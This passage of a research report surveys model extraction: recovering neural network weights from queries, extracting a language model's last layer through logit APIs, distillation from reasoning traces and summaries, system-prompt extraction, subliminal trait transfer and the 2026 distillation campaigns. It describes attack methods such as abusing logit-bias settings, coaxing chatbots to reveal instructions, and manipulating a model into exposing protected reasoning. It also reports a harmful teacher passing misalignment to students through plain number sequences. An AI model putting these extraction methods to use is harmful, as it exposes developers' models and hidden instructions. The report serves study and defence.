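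Deeper layers are harder to recover because the inspector no longer controls their inputs directly. For any one query, about half the neurons in the preceding layer output zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect, and the inspector must piece together each neuron's weights from many kinks. The search also finds kinks from all layers together. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov sort them by running the first-layer calculation on every kink. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give matching weights, while those from deeper layers give unrelated ones. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, until the researchers added a step that refines each layer before moving to the next.

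### What no query can distinguish

In the one-neuron example, the output reveals only the product of the two weights, which is 6. The developer's version has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, but 6 × ReLU(x − 2) + 1 is the same function. Any ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way by any positive factor. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders.

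No query can reveal the weights of a neuron that stays off for every permitted input, because the neuron never affects the output. A neuron that stays on for every permitted input acts as a linear step, which the inspector can merge into the next layer.

An inspector can determine even less about the parameters if the model returns only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged. The labels therefore can't reveal the logits' overall scale or any amount added to all of them, just as w1 couldn't be recovered in the loan model.

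Researchers therefore aim for functional equivalence. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets this goal and traces the problem to Eric Baum's work in 1991. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that, for networks with smooth S-shaped neurons instead of ReLUs, the outputs determine the architecture and weights up to trivial changes such as reordering. The outputs of ReLU networks may not determine the weights as closely. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov produced some copies whose outputs matched the original's to about 13 decimal places, but they could not match up the weights, and they suspect that further symmetries exist.

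None of this hinders someone who wants a working copy, but it matters to an inspector who wants to show that a deployed model contains the weights in a file the developer has declared. Comparing the numbers directly could fail even if the two models behave identically, so the inspector must first match up the neurons and their scales.

### From one hidden layer to eight

The 2020 attack copied small networks almost exactly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. This took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸, whereas an earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues had a worst-case error of about 34 on a network of the same shape. A second network, with three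 layers of weights and only 4,020 parameters, took about 370,000 queries.

Guessing signs had seemed to be the main obstacle for deeper networks. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) replaced the guessing with a measurement. They nudged the input to either side of a kink and compared the effects, since a nudge passes through the neuron only on the active side. The time needed then grew only polynomially with the size of the network, so wide layers no longer made the attack impractical. They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters, but in that experiment they took the sizes of the weights as known and recovered only their signs.

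Foerster and colleagues showed in 2024 that this assumption had hidden the real bottleneck. When they ran the whole attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer in 36 hours and none in the eighth, even with all the preceding layers given.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found two causes. The equations for deeper layers often contained too little independent information to have a single solution, and the method sometimes attributed kinks from later layers to the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only the networks' outputs. The larger network had about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer, and extracting it took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours on a desktop processor.

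They recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy was fully reliable on only about 73% of the input space, where its relative error was at most 0.036%. This is because the few missing weights were in later layers, where even one can affect a large share of inputs. The method cannot recover some weights, however many queries the inspector sends. If all the kinks of one neuron lie where a neuron in the previous layer is off, the weight between the two has no effect at those kinks, although it may matter elsewhere. In a related experiment, doubling the number of critical points raised coverage for one network only from 74.1% to 74.8%. With 16 neurons per layer instead of eight, the full attack failed at the seventh layer.

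### When the network returns only labels

Labels have no slope to measure, but the boundary between two labels also consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. An inspector can therefore combine the boundary search from the loan example with the search for kinks. The inspector finds a point on the boundary by halving, measures which way the boundary faces, follows it until it bends, and measures again.

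The change of direction at a bend depends on the weights of the neuron that caused it. One bend is not enough to determine those weights, because the inspector knows only which way each piece of the boundary faces. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extraction meets Distillation* that, under standard conditions, two different bends from the same first-layer neuron are enough if the network has at least three inputs. The inspector must therefore work out which bends come from the same neuron.

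Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but its running time grew exponentially. A 2025 attack by Carlini, Adi Shamir and others ran in polynomial time in theory. In practice, it sorted the bends by comparing every pair, and the researchers estimated that this step alone would take weeks of computing in a real attack with a million bends. Their tests on trained networks avoided the problem by reading the network's internals.

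*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to sort the bends. For each bend, the method calculates approximate weights for the neuron, then groups the bends whose weights point in the same direction. For 2,000 bends, this cut the time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

They also extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image, and max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring results. Because the layer uses the same kernel across the whole image, bends from different places give information about the same few weights. The researchers used this to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network. An earlier attack that used the raw outputs needed about a thirteenth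 as many queries to recover the same layers.

Ito and colleagues then carried out what they describe as the first label-only extraction of trained deep networks without any inside information. The 2025 team had also given a complete demonstration, but on an artificial network whose weights it had arranged to make the signs easy to find. Ito and colleagues determine signs from the bends they have already collected. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the boundary only on the neuron's active side, so over about 50 bends, the alignment between the boundary and the weights varies more on that side. In a test with noise-free data, this method gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

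They extracted four networks, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on pictures of digits or clothing. They recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. This test does not measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

All these attacks on convolutional networks still assumed that the architecture was known. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) inferred it from the weights recovered from individual kinks. If those weights are zero except in a patch of five by five pixels, the kernel is five by five. The smallest distance between two patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step, and patches cut off at the edge of the image show that the developer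 padded the image with zeros. The researchers recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs or from labels. In one case, recovering the architecture took about 17 seconds of an extraction that lasted less than three minutes.

| Work | Answers used | Part recovered | Queries | Time | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw output | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons, about 100,000 parameters | 3 million | Under 1 hour | Output error at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
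| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Raw output | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 25,000 parameters | 930 million | 19.5 hours | Relative error at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Label | 2 convolutional layers, about 2,600 parameters | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | Weight error at most about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Ito and colleagues | Label | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons, about 14,000 parameters | 106 billion | Over 1 hour, not counting the collection of bends | Same label on 99.7% to 99.9% of random inputs |

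At 1,000 queries a second, a label-only attack that uses 106 billion queries would take more than three years. The researchers could send that many because they were running the networks themselves.

### What the demonstrations take for granted

Most of these attacks assume that the inspector knows the model's architecture and can send any list of numbers as input. Commercial services seldom offer these conditions. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, for example, searched a region in which every pixel could range from −1,000 to 1,000. An ordinary greyscale image file allows only 256 levels per pixel, so it can hold neither such extreme values nor the tiny steps needed to measure a slope.

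The attacks also need exact arithmetic. In the experiments that used raw outputs, the networks calculated and returned their answers with 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expected that adding noise or returning only the label would easily break their attack. The later work succeeds with labels alone, at least for small networks and with many more queries, but it still relies on consistent and precise answers from the network.

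The method depends on kinks, so it does not directly work on networks with smooth neurons. Researchers have since adapted it to some other neuron types, including PReLU, which has a different slope on each side of the kink. The attacked networks are also small. Even the one with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons had only 1.2 million parameters, whereas a large language model has billions and uses attention layers that the attacks do not cover.

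Some headline results also depend on information that an outsider would not have. Chen, Tang and colleagues used only labels for their convolutional networks, but in a test on a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs they used the network's gradients to find the bends. Biswas and colleagues had access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights, and they call their result assisted extraction. Even with this help, their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. When they searched for the signs in smaller networks without access to the true weights, the signs were less accurate but the final copies still agreed closely with the originals, so close agreement does not prove that the parameters have been recovered.

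A regulator may be able to obtain gradients or exact outputs by legal order, which would make these conditions easier to meet. But a regulator with that much power could usually ask for the weights. Equation solving is probably the most practical of these methods for an honest inspector, because many scoring formulas used in lending and similar decisions are simple enough for it.

### The last layer of a language model

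In 2024 two teams showed that part of a commercial language model could also be recovered exactly. Their method uses the model's final step, which is linear. Before choosing a token, the model reduces the text so far to a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits, z = Wh.

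The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, which limits the logits a model can produce. A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why. Its matrix W is in the second column, and the other columns give the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
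| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| perhaps | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| never | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For every token, the logit for prompt C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A. An inspector could therefore see, without knowing W or h, that the third answer adds no new information. Neither would any further answer. Each answer contains four numbers, but all the answers lie in a two-dimensional plane, so counting the independent answers reveals the width, d. With a real model, small arithmetic errors obscure the count, so the inspector uses singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the answers vary along them. The variation drops sharply after the d-th direction.

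The same calculation yields the last layer, apart from one ambiguity. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

The inspector can therefore recover WG but cannot determine G. In the toy model, replacing the two hidden numbers with their sum and difference, and adjusting W to match, would leave the answers unchanged. This ambiguity is a more general form of the reordering and rescaling that prevent an inspector from recovering a ReLU network's exact weights.

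Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI models. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time until they entered the top five, then read off their values and subtracted the amount added. Repeating this gave them the full list. For less than $20 they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found, but did not publish, the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

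Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached a similar result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. A model's size also depends on the number and design of its layers, so knowing the width only narrows the possibilities.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped customers from using the score adjustment to alter the log-probabilities it returned, which blocked the method that recovered the full list with relatively few queries. The researchers showed that even when an interface hides log-probabilities, an inspector who can still adjust scores can raise one token's score until it overtakes the most likely token, and so measure the gap between them by repeated halving. This is the same boundary search used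 on the loan model, and it needs many more queries than the blocked method.

The results cover only the last layer, so they now matter mainly as history for anyone hoping to copy a model, but they are more useful for identifying models. The plane in which a model's logits lie depends on its last layer, so Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the plane as a fingerprint. An auditor could compare a full set of logits with the planes of known models to identify which one produced them. The auditor could also repeat the measurement over time to detect some of the unannounced updates that make findings hard to reproduce.

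In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the same three researchers added a finer constraint. Many models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the last layer, which confines the logits to the surface of an ellipse with as many dimensions as the hidden state. Producing outputs on this surface is very hard without the model's parameters, so anyone who knows the ellipse can check whether an output came from the model. The researchers could extract the ellipse from small models but judged this infeasible for commercial ones. An ellipse in d dimensions has roughly d²/2 unknown coefficients, so for a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, an outsider would need more than eight million complete lists of logits.

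## How closely can a language model be copied from the text it writes?

Most users of a commercial language model see only the text it writes. Text contains no slopes or logits, so the equation-solving methods do not work on it. A rival can still train a second model, the student, to imitate the text of the first, the teacher. This is called distillation. It does not involve recovering the teacher's weights, so the student can differ from the teacher in size and design.

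### Training a student on a teacher's answers

The copier begins by choosing prompts. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, notes that developers can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The copier then collects the teacher's answers and usually throws out the bad ones, which is easy in mathematics and programming because software can check the results. The student is normally a model that someone has already pretrained, often one with open weights. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, by lowering this loss:

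loss = −[ln p(y1 | x) + ln p(y2 | x, y1) + ln p(y3 | x, y1, y2) + …]

Here x is the prompt, y1, y2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the tokens before it.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that, for one particular applicant, writes "approve" 62% of the time and "refuse" 38% of the time. A single answer reveals only one of the two words. If the copier asks 100 times, the share of approvals will typically fall within about five percentage points of 62%. A student trained on enough of these answers reaches its lowest average loss by also writing "approve" 62% of the time. In general,

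average loss = H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

H(T) measures the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which the student cannot change. KL(T ‖ S) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. The average covers only the prompts the copier sent. On any other prompt, the student's behaviour depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises from the examples.

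Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions. A good score alone does not show that the teacher contributed anything, so the most informative comparisons are with the same student before training and with a student trained on a similar amount of text from another source. Nearly all the experiments on language models described below measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they do not show whether the student repeats the teacher's mistakes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available for training.

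### Imitating style in 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The imitation models looked impressive at first, with human raters judging about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

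On tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, however, the students scored little or no better than before on tasks that the imitation data hardly covered. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers that raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake for correct ones. Adding more imitation data made little difference, but starting from a larger base model helped considerably. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a vast amount of text, and a much smaller collection of answers can contain only a fraction of that knowledge.

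The same researchers had more success when they copied one skill at a time. They generated about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in a single factual test, and a student model trained on them closed much of its gap with ChatGPT on that test. Their sceptical conclusion therefore applies to cheap general copies, and a rival who wants only a particular skill may still be able to copy it.

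### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers without using R1's examples, the model solved 47%.

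Much smaller collections can also work. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions and reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the AIME rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer.

A model can learn far more from a reasoning trace than from a final answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a single whole number, but a trace may contain thousands of tokens that show how to divide up the problem, test an idea and recover from an error. Even so, 1,000 examples cannot teach a model much mathematics. The student model probably acquired most of what it needed in pretraining and learned from the traces how to use it. If so, it already had much of the ability that appears to have been copied.

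Reinforcement learning can improve the student further after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. DeepSeek's comparison had favoured distillation, possibly because its teacher, R1, was much stronger than the 14-billion-parameter teacher in the 2026 paper.

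The order matters because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the student sometimes finds one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, so a student that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made it more likely to succeed on the first attempt. They tried the combination only on models of up to three billion parameters.

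### Rebuilding hidden traces

Commercial providers now usually show a short summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained an "inversion model" to generate a full trace from a question, answer and summary. For training data, they used traces from an open model and had another model summarise them. They then applied the inversion model to the commercial teacher model's answers and summaries, and trained student models on the synthetic traces it produced.

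Their commercial teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 questions cost them $173. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To train the inversion model, they used either R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the students' scores in percent on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems). GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench.

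| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Synthetic traces, using the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
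| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Synthetic traces, using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |

Students trained on the synthetic traces did far better than those trained on the answers and summaries, but this gap overstates the method's benefit, because training on answers and summaries made the students worse than they had been at the start. Compared with the untrained students, those trained on synthetic traces made with the weak model improved modestly, and Llama barely improved on JEEBench. Synthetic traces made with R1 helped more, but R1's own traces did at least as well in three of the four columns and required no queries to GPT-5.4 mini.

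Qwen's result on JEEBench with the weak model is the best evidence that the students learned something from GPT-5.4 mini. Training directly on the weak model's traces lowered Qwen's score to 19.7%, but Qwen reached 31.6% when the same traces were used only to train the inversion model. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when the teacher is far better than any open model. More queries also helped. With 15,000 questions and the R1-based inversion model, Qwen scored 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench. None of the synthetic traces from GPT-5.4 mini improved either student's score on a programming test.

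Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as a teacher, because its real traces are available for comparison. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench after training on synthetic traces made using the weak model, and 43.7% after training on the real ones. The synthetic traces shared only about half their words with the originals. This need not matter to a rival as long as the student improves, but an inspector should not treat a synthetic trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, since the inversion model writes plausible reasoning for an answer it has already been given.

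Javaheri and colleagues found an even simpler method that doesn't require training an inversion model. They had a small, ordinary language model expand the summaries and answers. After distillation and reinforcement learning, student models trained on the expanded summaries improved about as much as those trained on full traces. The researchers also used this method to copy reasoning skills from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model.

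OpenAI's own results suggest that the original traces are still more useful. For *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), researchers collected programming and defensive cybersecurity work from a teacher model in the company's Astra class. They trained one copy of a student model on the exact traces and another on the summaries that users see, then gave both some reinforcement learning. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests. The budget is the amount of text the student could produce while working, in weighted tokens.

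| Test | Stage and budget | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

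At the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces did better on both tests. Reinforcement learning narrowed its lead on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. At the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which hurts its score when it has to stop early.

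OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much skill a rival can copy, but Javaheri and colleagues concluded that summaries reveal nearly as much as the traces do. The conclusions may differ because OpenAI trained its student on the summaries themselves, whereas Javaheri and colleagues first expanded them into longer traces. OpenAI's searches for software vulnerabilities were also much longer tasks than Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics problems, so its summaries may have left out more of the useful detail. OpenAI's experiment shows that one student learned more from exact traces than from unexpanded summaries on long tasks, but it did not compare exact traces with a determined rival's reconstructions.

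### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student may also learn things from a teacher's text that no reader could find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

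The researchers repeated the experiment with a different teacher, whose training on insecure code had made it broadly harmful. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while students trained on numbers from normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

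The effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the preference. The preference did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which an OpenAI developer said started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and learning the trait then changes two of the teacher's weights by 0.2 and −0.1. Take an unrelated prompt on which the output rises by one unit for each unit added to either weight. The teacher's output on this prompt has changed by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. To imitate it, the student raises both weights by equal amounts, in the direction (0.1, 0.1). The overlap between the two changes is

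0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.01

The overlap is positive, so the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. In general, if Δ is the teacher's change and g lists how strongly each weight affects the output, the student moves along (g·Δ)g. The overlap between this movement and Δ is (g·Δ)², which cannot be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for small enough training steps. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its g is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

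The effect also appeared in a pair of small image networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits, and both networks had some extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified more than half of real digits correctly, provided it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

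This route is probably unimportant for a rival with its own base model. It matters more to developers who distil their own models, because they may start teacher and student from the same weights. An inspector could read the training file for such a student, find nothing wrong, and still miss a trait that the student has picked up. The inspector would also need to know which model wrote the file and whether that model started from the same weights as the student.

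### Inferring hidden instructions

A chatbot's hidden instructions (its system prompt) are text, so an outsider may be able to recover them exactly, which is impossible for the weights. The simplest approach is to persuade the chatbot to repeat them. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2024) tested this on 11 models and found that simple requests often worked.

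A chatbot can also make up a convincing set of instructions, so the three researchers compared the answers to several different requests. Invented instructions tend to vary more between requests than real ones do. This let the researchers identify genuine extractions with high precision without knowing the secret text.

Other methods infer the hidden prompt without the chatbot revealing it directly. Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a model to infer a hidden prompt from the probabilities another model assigns to the next token. It recovered 27% of Llama 2 prompts word for word. Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) used only the answers to ordinary questions. Their reconstructions usually kept the meaning of the instructions but not the wording.

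These tests all used models that are now old, and developers have since trained chatbots to keep their instructions private, so the success rates are only a rough guide to current systems. Inference from ordinary answers can also miss rules that the inspector's questions don't trigger. For example, if an operator tells a chatbot never to mention a certain competitor and the inspector never asks about that market, the answers will contain no sign of the rule. A regulator who can demand the system prompt should do so, and can then use extraction to check whether the operator handed over the real one.

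### The campaigns of 2026

The accusations against Chinese laboratories became much more detailed in 2026. On February 12, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic published the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

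In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the attack to between April 22 and June 5. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives numbers for five.

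| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it did with Claude, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces, software engineering and agent tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed on customers' requests and extracted reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on customers' requests and extracted reasoning traces |
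| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned up reasoning traces |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Turned its own customers' sessions into training examples |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a company to resell access to American models and record the exchanges. The totals in the table can't be used as a ranking because they cover such different periods, and the figure for Alibaba partly overlaps with the one from June.

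The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training text a laboratory gained. Some companies used Claude to grade other models' answers or write practice tasks. Zhipu had more than three million exchanges with Claude in ten days in June, but Anthropic says most were for cleaning up text Zhipu had already collected.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, and its customers believed the replies came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If this is right, an auditor who tested Kimi during that period may have been testing Claude part of the time. A black-box test measures whatever system produced the answers, which may not be the model named on the website.

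OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller campaign. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and about 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the activity. The operators manipulated the model into writing out its protected reasoning as ordinary text, without breaking the encryption. The 16,000 prompts are attempts, and 日本時事新聞 notes that the figure does not show how many succeeded.

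The evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and details attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published plans. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic holds the records. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

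The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September supported these accusations by naming six companies, and it included advice for AI providers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* cautions that heavy use alone does not prove distillation, because large business customers can produce similar traffic. Investigators need to connect the behaviour of many accounts to distinguish distillation from ordinary business use.

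### How much did the copying contribute?

DeepSeek has denied an earlier version of the charge. During peer review of its R1 paper at *Nature* in 2025, its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some containing AI-generated text. Javaheri and colleagues describe the allegations as rebutted and then revived. The denial concerns R1, so it does not cover Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek's traffic in 2026. Moonshot had not replied to CyberScoop's request for comment on its Kimi K3 model when the article appeared in July.

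Companies and governments disagree most about what these campaigns show about China's progress. Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend significantly on abilities taken from American models, and that these advances do not prove that restrictions on chip exports have failed. In September it added that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising copying, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export restrictions.

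The campaigns collected enough exchanges to matter for training. DeepSeek trained its successful R1 student models on about 800,000 examples, and Anthropic counted 15 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic says its own experiments produced substantial gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But a laboratory still has to pretrain a capable base model, and experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the final performance. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could hardly have been enough by themselves to produce a leading model.

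Measuring how much the copied material contributed would require training the same model twice, once with it and once without. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, especially on reasoning and programming, but nobody outside them can say how much.

### What the student inherits

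A copy best learns the skills covered by the copier's questions, along with the original model's style. It also improves at some tasks the questions didn't cover. Anthropic reports that distillation from a leading model can improve a student model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. A provider that blocks dangerous questions may therefore still pass on some dangerous abilities to the copy.

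Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, because the student keeps its own architecture and starts from its own pretrained weights. The student is also unlikely to match the teacher's behaviour in areas the prompts did not cover. In the earlier jailbreak experiments, even models trained on identical data differed greatly, and a distilled student usually has much less in common with its teacher than those models had with each other. Testing a model distilled from Claude is therefore unlikely to show a regulator how Claude fails.

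A distilled copy can learn caution from the original model only if its training material contains examples of it. Someone who asks the original only about programming, or deletes every refusal, gives the copy no refusals to learn from. The copy also doesn't learn filters that run outside the original model, because they are not in the text. Two findings that seem to conflict are therefore compatible. Anthropic says that the protections it builds into Claude do not carry over to a distilled copy, while Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less likely to produce toxic text.

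Political censorship is a similar case. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open-weight models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that avoids many questions sensitive to the Chinese government. The students improved at finance but were no more censored than before. One would expect this if the teacher and students had different starting weights and the training text was about finance. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells such models. They also found that a student trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score as one trained on DeepSeek's, so the teacher may have contributed little even to the students' financial skill in this experiment.

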